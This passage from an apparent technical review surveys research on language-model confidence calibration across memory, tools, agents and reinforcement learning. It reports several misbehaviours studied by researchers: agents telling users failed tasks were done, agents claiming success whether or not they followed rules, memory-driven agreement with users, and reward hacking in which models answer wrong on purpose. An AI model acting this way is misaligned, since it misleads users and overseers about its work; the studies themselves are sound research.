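The design has some limits as a test of learning from a record. Models received results only for the offers they accepted, so a model that had become too cautious would get no evidence of it. The system prompt also included an instruction to treat an accepted job that failed as a sign of overconfidence. That instruction was there from the first offer, so it can't by itself explain the later changes, but a record without it might have had less effect. The results also stayed within one context, so the experiment didn't test software that summarises results, stores them and retrieves them later. It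 is still the nearest controlled test of how persistent memory might affect calibration as a model's own results accumulate.

### Fifty graded predictions

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, tested a finished record that carries over to new questions. A model first plays 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions from TruthfulQA. It answers, states its confidence c, and then sees the right answer and a score:

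right: log₂(4c)  wrong: log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

A confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. A confidence of 90% gains 1.85 points if the answer is right and loses 2.91 if it is wrong. Before each new question, software then inserts a log of the game with running averages and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The new questions cover academic subjects, trivia and school maths. The full method also includes an instruction to think step by step. The table gives averages over four models and the three sets of questions.

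| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With record | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues report that the full method reduces ECE by 58%. Most of the reduction comes from the reasoning, which raised accuracy by 14 points. On school maths, the reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 13% to 85%, so the model's ECE would have fallen a lot even if its confidence had not changed. The record alone cut average ECE by 0.032, or about 10%. Adding the record to the reasoning cut ECE by another 0.036 but lowered AUROC.

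The average AUROC for the record alone also combines gains for some models with losses for others. It rose for Llama (from 0.565 to 0.606) and Gemma 3 27B (0.558 to 0.651), whose confidence had been only slightly better than chance at finding mistakes. It fell for o3-mini (0.720 to 0.684) and gpt-oss-20B (0.721 to 0.692), which had started higher. On this evidence, a record of past results can lower confidence fairly reliably, but the company can't count on it to improve discrimination.

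The exact scores seem to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a linear rule, which gives c − 1/4 points for a right answer and takes away the same amount for a wrong one. This rule is not proper, although they describe it as proper. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 1/4), so a model that is 60% sure does best by stating the highest confidence allowed. Records from this game still worked nearly as well, with an average ECE 0.011 higher, so the models were probably responding to the tally of right and wrong answers, or to the verdict, and not to the incentive. Ten rounds often worked about as well as 50, while 100 rounds made Llama's ECE on academic questions worse (0.382, compared with 0.329 for 50).

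*REHEARSE* leaves post hoc recalibration out of the comparison on the grounds that recalibration needs graded answers. But the game also needs 50 graded answers, so a formula fitted to those answers would have been the natural baseline. Including it would have shown how well it performs, which might be badly, since corrections often fail to carry over between subjects.

No controlled test seems to have compared a model's calibration with and without a memory system that stores and retrieves its graded predictions from earlier sessions. The idea that an assistant becomes better calibrated the longer a customer uses it is therefore untested.

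### Guesses that turn into facts

Memory products mostly store facts about users, and they can remove doubt when they do. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied two products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to rewrite conversations as short facts. In one test, a conversation mentioned that an employee called Alice had become an administrator. She later lost those rights in a session that the memory system was not given. Both products stored her promotion as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the access controller, then wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with mem0's memory and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. It wrongly approved none when the original conversation included the correction.

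Kwon also gave five models the same false claim in different words. When the memory read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five approved every request that an administrator could make. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", two models approved none and the other three approved far fewer. The models therefore responded to doubt when the text still expressed it. Labeling the memory "unverified" worked unevenly. Telling the models to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but it had the same problem as a uniform shift in confidence, because the models then referred every request to a human even when the memory was correct. Adding a reliable staff directory as a second source restored correct decisions in all three models tested.

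*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that qualifications drift as a system repeatedly consolidates its memories. Stricter checking can also lead to valid memories being rejected. When a checker had to confirm four additional true statements, the share of valid memories that Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

Some stored "facts" were guesses from the start. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a fictional user and asked for personalised texts, such as a gift recommendation or a description of the user's home. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user weren't adequately supported by the three facts. The tasks partly explain this, since nobody can describe an unseen home without inventing something. But when the researchers asked directly for a list of what the facts implied, with evidence, only 0.7% to 4.6%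 of the models' inferences were wrong. The models could evidently tell supported claims from guesses, but often didn't do so when writing the personalised texts.

In a pilot with eight rounds of conversation, the average number of inferred traits in GPT-5.5's memory grew from 18.5 to 125. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 kept the trait "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described a first pleasure trip to a big city. The pilot had only two fictional users, and its prompt included an instruction to keep earlier entries, which caused some of the growth.

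Newer memory systems are designed to preserve uncertainty. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) keeps unresolved guesses in a separate buffer that the model answering the user never reads, and describes another system, BeliefMem, that assigns probabilities to competing beliefs. Keeping a memory current is harder. In *DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark with 15 months of simulated user history, none of the five memory systems tested both retained the facts that stayed true and replaced the ones that changed.

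### Agreement with the user

A stored profile can also change answers that should have nothing to do with the user. Suppose the tax model's memory includes a note that a customer is an accountant who is certain that home gyms are deductible. If she then asks a neutral question about home gyms, the note can bias the model toward agreeing with her, even though it doesn't change the correct answer. *PersistBench* (2026) tests situations like this and identifies three failures: models repeat the user's stored belief, flatter the user's identity, or defer to the user's claimed expertise.

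*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with giving the model the old conversations directly. Across five models, the three memory systems led models to agree with the user more, which made their answers less correct. The step that extracts memories from the conversation caused a substantial part of the increase in agreement, possibly because it keeps the user's opinion and drops the discussion around it, much as mem0 dropped the hedges. These tests measure agreement, not stated confidence, so they don't show how much a profile would change the tax model's 90%.

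### Confidence in longer contexts

Memory also makes the context longer. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) write that an agent's expanding context makes its verbalized confidence "increasingly inflated and unreliable". Their pilot study measured how well confidence predicted success, but not how confidence changed as the context grew. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes the claim in support of its own finding that agents are overconfident, but that finding does not address the effect of context length.

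In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tracked the confidence of ten models as they worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per problem and estimated their chance of success after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence first rose quickly on the problems they would solve and then rose slowly on the ones they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Each model's context accumulated its own work but included no information about whether its earlier predictions were correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents are also overconfident about finished work.

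Extra text may raise confidence even when the work is identical. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated the same partial solutions higher on average when its context included additional material. But extra text does not always inflate confidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' final confidence was 15 points above their earlier average on tasks they got right and 6 points below it on tasks they got wrong. This divergence appeared in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence became less closely related to accuracy as the model had more to remember. The tax company should therefore check calibration at the context lengths its customers reach.

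### Out-of-date experience

Notes on how to do a task can mislead a model once the task changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had six models use simple calendar, task and mail services, then changed one detail of a service without notice. For example, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The service still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored that field, so it created events with nobody invited.

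With complete documentation available, models new to the task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of change. Models with out-of-date experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. They rarely looked anything up, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user that the task was done. Reporting failed tasks as done is a form of overconfidence, even though the models gave no numerical confidence estimates. More experience lowered the success rate after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

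The problem also appeared when a model wrote notes to a file and read them in a new session, so this part of the study did test memory across sessions, but it measured success rather than calibration. With notes and saved scripts, the success rate was 20 to 30 percentage points lower when the experience was outdated than when it was valid, compared with 53 points lower when the earlier task stayed in the conversation. Telling models that the service had changed barely helped. Telling them to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success from 46% to 91%, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

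A record of graded predictions can go out of date in the same way. If the company switches to a new model, the record describes a different model's mistakes, and the experiment with vision-language models suggests that the new model would follow it anyway.

Xu and colleagues also found that results can be misleading when researchers write a model's "history" themselves, as they often do. When the history came from the model's own earlier work, the measured harm from out-of-date experience was 0.54. When the researchers wrote the history and included a step that checked the result, the harm was only 0.11, because the models copied the check along with the outdated request. A hand-written record of predictions could mislead in the same way. If its invented entries express sensible doubt, a model may copy their tone and appear better calibrated than it would with a record of its own predictions.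 Barkan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of each model's own predictions.

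## Tools and multi-step tasks

A tool can change the overconfidence gap by changing how often the model is right, how confident it is, or both. Suppose a search tool raises the tax model's accuracy from 60% to 75% and its average confidence from 90% to 95%. The gap falls from 30 points to 20, but the model may be more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. A researcher who looked only at those answers could report that search had made overconfidence worse.

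### Search and code in a small model

Xuan and colleagues compared an evidence tool (search) with a verification tool (running Python code) in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-weight model. The model answered directly, with a prompt to use the tool, or after reinforcement learning on tool use, and only the last setting changed its weights. The search questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The maths problems came from MATH-500 and two years of AIME, a hard American school competition.

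Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then MCIP, the mean confidence on questions that the model missed in all three settings.

| Questions (tool) | No tool | Prompted tool | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (search) | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
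| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose when models used search and fell when they used code. The differences between using no tool and using the trained tool were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues conclude that evidence tools, such as search, cause severe overconfidence, while verification tools, such as code, reduce it.

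However, accuracy changed too, often by more than confidence did. If a is accuracy, r is average confidence on right answers and w is average confidence on wrong ones, then

gap = a × r + (1 − a) × w − a

The pilot results don't include r. If the model is at least as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, r lies between w and 1, so the gap lies between w − a and (1 − a) × w. The next table gives these estimates in percentage points, with the ECE that Xuan and colleagues report for the trained models.

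| Questions | No tool | Prompted tool | Tool after training | Reported ECE after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 72–74 | 56–59 | 52–54 | 53 |
| HotpotQA | 67–70 | 69–71 | 69–70 | 70 |
| AIME 2024 | 85 | 87 | 69–71 | 69 |
| AIME 2025 | 81–82 | 85 | 68–70 | 69 |
| MATH-500 | 34–36 | 43–47 | 12–20 | 15 |

This inference is rough because w comes only from questions missed in every setting, and confidence on the other wrong answers may differ. But the reported ECE falls inside the estimated range in all five cases, as expected if the trained models were overconfident throughout.

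On these estimates, prompted search made the model more confident in its mistakes on NQ but shrank the overall gap by about 15 points, because accuracy more than doubled. On MATH-500, prompted code lowered confidence in wrong answers by about 6 points but lowered accuracy by 15, so the gap probably grew. The dichotomy that Xuan and colleagues describe therefore holds for confidence in wrong answers but not for the gap.

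Even the difference in confidence may not come from the type of tool. The researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on maths, so their results can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. Confidence on the incorrectly answered maths problems also started at about 97%, so it had little room to rise.

### Training tool users to be calibrated

Xuan and colleagues then trained three small models to search, with a reward for calibration as well as accuracy. A reward based on the Brier score can encourage deliberate mistakes, so they designed one that always pays more for a right answer. For stated confidence q, the reward is:

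right: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)  wrong: −β₂q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ are positive, so a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong answer earns at most 0. If the two constants are equal, the reward is also a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

The table compares ordinary search training with the new reward on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions that the researchers didn't use in training.

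| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

The paper reports relative changes: a cut in ECE of up to 68% and a rise in AUROC of up to 17%. The largest cut took ECE from 0.610 to 0.192, and the largest rise added about 0.10 to AUROC on NQ. AUROC rose for every model on all three sets of search questions, so the training did more than lower confidence overall.

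In the main tests, the models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the researchers also tried live web search, the ordinary 3B model's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 34.8% to 76.2%. Even if the model had then stated 100% confidence in every answer, its overconfidence gap would have been only about 24 points, compared with an ECE of 0.610 (61 points) with the old search engine. So much of the miscalibration came from a poor search engine, which a company can replace without retraining the model.

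The same reward also improved calibration in the model that used code, lowering ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024. The model remained extremely overconfident on the AIME problems even with a verification tool and training aimed at calibration.

### Search in larger models

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests larger models on questions that require long web research. It is useful because it changes only the search engine and keeps the model, questions and documents the same. One engine, BM25, matches keywords, while the other uses a neural network to match meanings.

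| Model | Accuracy, keyword → neural | Calibration error, keyword → neural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5 → 9.1 |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6 → 16.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0 → 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0 → 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 51.6 → 44.1 |

Calibration error fell for seven of the nine models tested, all except o3 and Qwen3-32B. For each of the seven, it fell by fewer points than accuracy rose, which suggests that better search results raised confidence too. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its searches per question rose from about two to 18 and its accuracy from 24.9% to 42.9%. Its calibration error barely changed, from 41.0 to 40.3, so its confidence also seems to have risen, by about as much as its accuracy.

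Comparisons between different products are much weaker evidence about the effect of search. Xuan and colleagues cite *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese browsing test, as evidence that agents with tools are worse calibrated than models alone. On that test, DeepSeek-V3 without browsing had an accuracy of 8.7% and a calibration error of 72%, while Tencent's search product Yuanbao had an accuracy of 12.2% and a calibration error of 56%. Yuanbao did better on both measures, but the two systems differ in far more than web access.

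*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models' forecasts with and without search on 150 questions from a prediction market. Each model forecast every question at five points in the market's life, and search returned only pages published before the date of the forecast. Each model's score was 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market's, so zero means matching the market. Search improved the overall score of all ten models, with Claude Opus 4.5 going from about −0.59 to −0.07.

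The effect of search varied by subject. It helped all ten models on macroeconomics but hurt seven on politics, where GPT-5.2's score fell from −0.005 to −0.484. With only 30 markets per subject, some of this variation could be chance. The scores also combine calibration with discrimination, so we can't tell from them which one improved with search.

Kale (2025) reports the opposite overall result in *Look It Up*, whose tests were updated in August 2026. Four models answered 783 factual questions with and without their built-in search. With search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6%, but its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.27 and its Brier score from 0.11 to 0.31. All three measures also rose for GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale attributes the worse calibration to search inflating the models' confidence.

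Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE of 0.27, because a model that is right 84.6% of the time and states 100% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.154. The same problem affects all four models. Either they gave low confidence to many right answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers from the accuracy figures. Kale's counts are also inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy of 90.7% implies about 73 mistakes, but the breakdown of questions on which it searched includes 131 mistakes. These results are therefore weak evidence that search harms calibration.

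Errors in a test can also affect scores more than a tool does. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that developers often use to compare models with and without tools. On the corrected items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45, with no change to the model. The corrected questions are therefore better for measuring the effect of tools on this exam.

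A company can also use a model's confidence to decide when the model should search. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) asks a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly without searching, then corrects that estimate with isotonic regression. On PopQA, the correction reduced ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. The tax company could use estimates corrected this way to skip unnecessary searches.

### Confidence over many steps

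An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose filing a tax return takes two steps, and the model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time at each. If the mistakes are independent, 64% of returns are correct. If both steps always fail together, 80% are correct, and if they never fail together, 60% are. The confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so it doesn't show which case applies.

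An agent that is reliable at each step can still fail at long tasks. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

Agents also tend to be overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models only the description of a computer task and asked for their chance of success. Average confidence exceeded the success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The gaps grew to 15 and 41 points on a harder set of tasks, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect.

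An agent's confidence partway through a task is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters*, agents that searched the web stated their confidence at every step. Their final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. This is probably because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, an English-language browsing test, 87% of runs included at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. A low score halfway through may therefore reflect an approach that the agent is about to drop. Restarting after a low final score worked better than interrupting a run.

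Lin and colleagues similarly found that, in four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the current step number did. Combining results from all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

An agent's final confidence score can rank answers well and still be far too high. In *BrowseConf* (2025), agents' answers on BrowseComp with 90–94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. But accuracy was near zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average above 95%. Post hoc recalibration is well suited to such scores.

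### Asking coding agents to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues ran the most direct test of a prompt in multi-step work. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires substantial changes to real software. One copy of a model did the task, and another estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. The second copy could read the code but couldn't see any test results, so the experiment measured judgement without a verification tool.

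An ordinary reviewer judged whether the finished change, or patch, was correct. A bug-finding reviewer had instructions to look for problems first. Each table cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Model (success rate) | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 0.77, 0.53 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.53, 0.57 |
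| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 0.38, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.55 | 0.24, 0.64 |

Ordinary reviewers had more information than the models that estimated before the work, but their AUROC was lower in all three cases. The differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. On a browser dark-mode task, confidence rose from 45% before the work to 82% after a reviewer saw the patch, but the patch failed.

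Estimates made during the tasks were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), whereas useful estimates would have fallen more on the failures. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, so confidence doesn't always fall during a task.

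The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest ECE for every model. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% confidence to a one-line patch that added a field to a list, but the patch failed. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the patch 25%.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the prompt improved discrimination by comparing how far it lowered confidence on successful and failed patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, a nearly uniform shift. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviewer's confidence scores reached an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the new prompt. An ECE that low is hard to achieve on 100 tasks unless the formula was fitted to those same tasks, but even a much worse result on new tasks would beat the prompt.

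For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. AUROC also rose. But the p-values were 0.18 and 0.09, meaning that differences at least this large would occur in about 18% and 9% of experiments even if the prompt had no such effect. With only 22 successful tasks for Gemini and 27 for Claude, the test couldn't reliably detect a modest effect.

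Even with the bug-finding prompt, the reviewers' estimates were worse than stating the model's overall success rate on every task. That constant estimate would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the bug-finding reviewers scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

The bug-finding prompt also led reviewers to take more steps, an average of 23.4 per task instead of 12.7, and they cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. Any gain in discrimination could therefore come from the additional inspection or from the wording of the question. Giving the ordinary reviewer the same number of steps would help separate the two explanations.

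### When the tests pass

A verification tool's result covers only what the tool checks. Coding agents often write their own tests, and a misunderstanding that produces faulty code can produce a faulty test too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on series of 20 requests for the same software. Hidden tests checked each result, but the agents never saw the outcome. They declared work finished once their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When asked to review finished code, models judged it correctly 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

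On average, the agents left the software fully working after 51% of the series. This rose to 59% when agents whose code failed an outside check were told only that it had failed and given one chance to repair it. Depending on the model, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failed test. The experiment measured success rather than stated confidence. But the agents could run code throughout and still reported faulty work as complete, which shows why access to a code interpreter doesn't guarantee good calibration.

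The same thing can happen when a model writes code to do some other task, as the tax model would. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), agents managed orders, stock and staff scheduling in business software. One task allowed purchases only from American vendors. The agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in each vendor's name instead of checking the address. The code ran without an error, so the agent got no sign of the mistake. Across the 20 scenarios, the agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had followed the rules. A tax script could likewise run without an error while using last year's rates.

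Some tasks, such as data analysis, have no obvious test. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) asked a reviewing agent how often repeating an analysis with slightly different reasonable choices would give a more positive conclusion. The agent's estimates correlated with the results of actual repeats at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when they didn't. Repeating the analysis was a much better guide than asking the agent.

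Another option is to add a second model that predicts failures. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) kept a coding agent's weights fixed, trained a small model to read its output, and fitted a formula to the results of past runs. On one set of software tasks, this method predicted whether the agent's next piece of code would run without an error with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. When software used these predictions to block risky code and ask for a new plan, the share of code runs that failed fell from 21% to 15%. But the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%, partly because the software blocked some code that would have worked.

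## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Retraining can improve or worsen calibration. Most developers train models to give answers that are correct or that people prefer, so any change in calibration is a side effect.

### How training damages calibration

Two common kinds of reward do not train a model to express doubt. The first comes from reward models, which often score confident answers higher, as supporters of the training view stress. The second, common for maths, code and factual questions, comes from an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the tax model has a probability p of being right and states confidence q, its expected reward is p whatever q is, so stating 100% every time does not lower its reward.

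Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for why confidence goes up when the reward ignores q. The expected reward equals the total probability the model gives to correct responses, so training can maximise it by putting all the probability on one correct response. Splitting the probability between two correct responses gives the same expected reward, so their claim that every optimum puts it all on one is too strong, but no optimum leaves any probability on wrong answers. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty on the training questions, and that certainty can carry over to questions it gets wrong. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence on competition maths rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

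Whether ordinary reinforcement learning appears to damage calibration depends on the test questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence before and after this training, as reported in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026).

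| Model and training questions | Source | ECE, same kind of question | ECE, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Damani and colleagues | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | Wang and colleagues | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Lee and Lee | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | Lee and Lee | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
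| Llama 8B (distilled), maths | Lee and Lee | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |

In all six cases, ECE fell on the kind of question used in training, while on other kinds ECE rose and AUROC fell. Changes in accuracy explain much of the difference in ECE. In the first row, training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%, but accuracy elsewhere barely moved (53.3% to 53.9%). After training, this model's ECE and Brier score on HotpotQA were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time and writes 100% on every answer would get the same scores. A developer who tested it only on HotpotQA would still report that training had improved calibration, because ECE fell.

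### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues repair the reward by adding a penalty based on the Brier score. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains q, and it is never positive, so the expected reward is highest when q = p, the true chance of being right. Suppose the tax model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 90%, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If it states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. The ordinary reward would average 0.6 in both cases.

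The other term, p², rises with p, so the model's expected reward is also highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for other proper scoring rules if the penalty is bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. The logarithmic score doesn't qualify because its penalty is unbounded.

The method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), was tested on Qwen2.5-7B. The main training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score. The new tasks in the table are six sets of questions on trivia, maths, science and common sense.

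| System | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | New tasks: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

The paper's main result is the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but a company could get close to it by replacing every 100% from the ordinary model with 63%. The rise in AUROC is more important, because replacing scores this way could not produce it. The rise also carried over to the new tasks, as the training view predicts. Calibration on those tasks was still poor, with an ECE of 0.21. When the model gave several contradictory answers to one of their questions, its confidence scores for those answers often added up to more than 100%.

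Training on 15,000 maths problems gave similar but smaller gains. ECE on maths was 0.39 before training, 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR. On new tasks, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.49 and 0.52 for the ordinary reward. In one variant, the model first studied 500 analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written of the model's solutions. This raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

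After training with the ordinary reward, the model's token probabilities still contained some information about its errors. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. At least for questions like these, a company with access to token probabilities could have fitted Platt scaling to them instead of doing the calibration training. On new tasks, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60.

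Part of RLCR's gain comes from its prompt, which includes a request to analyse possible mistakes. Giving the ordinary model the same prompt cut its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on new tasks. The RLCR model without the analysis had ECEs of 0.09 and 0.26, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Rewards that teach a model to fail

The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, a model earns the highest reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, which Tan and colleagues describe as confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B under a range of rewards to see how much this matters in practice. The table gives accuracy after training. The last three columns use a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

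| Reward | Maths (BigMath, medium) | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 74.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 75.2% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 69.8% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

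By the end of training, models trained with hackable rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that did this on every question would be useless, even though its ECE and Brier score would both be a perfect zero.

Doubling the penalty does subtler harm. If the model accurately reports its probability p of being correct, the single Brier penalty averages p(1 − p). Doubling it makes the expected reward p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong. Consistent with this, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 16% of its original value on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones. The same reward did no visible damage on BigMath but drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, another set of maths problems, so a developer who tried it on only one dataset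 could easily miss the problem.

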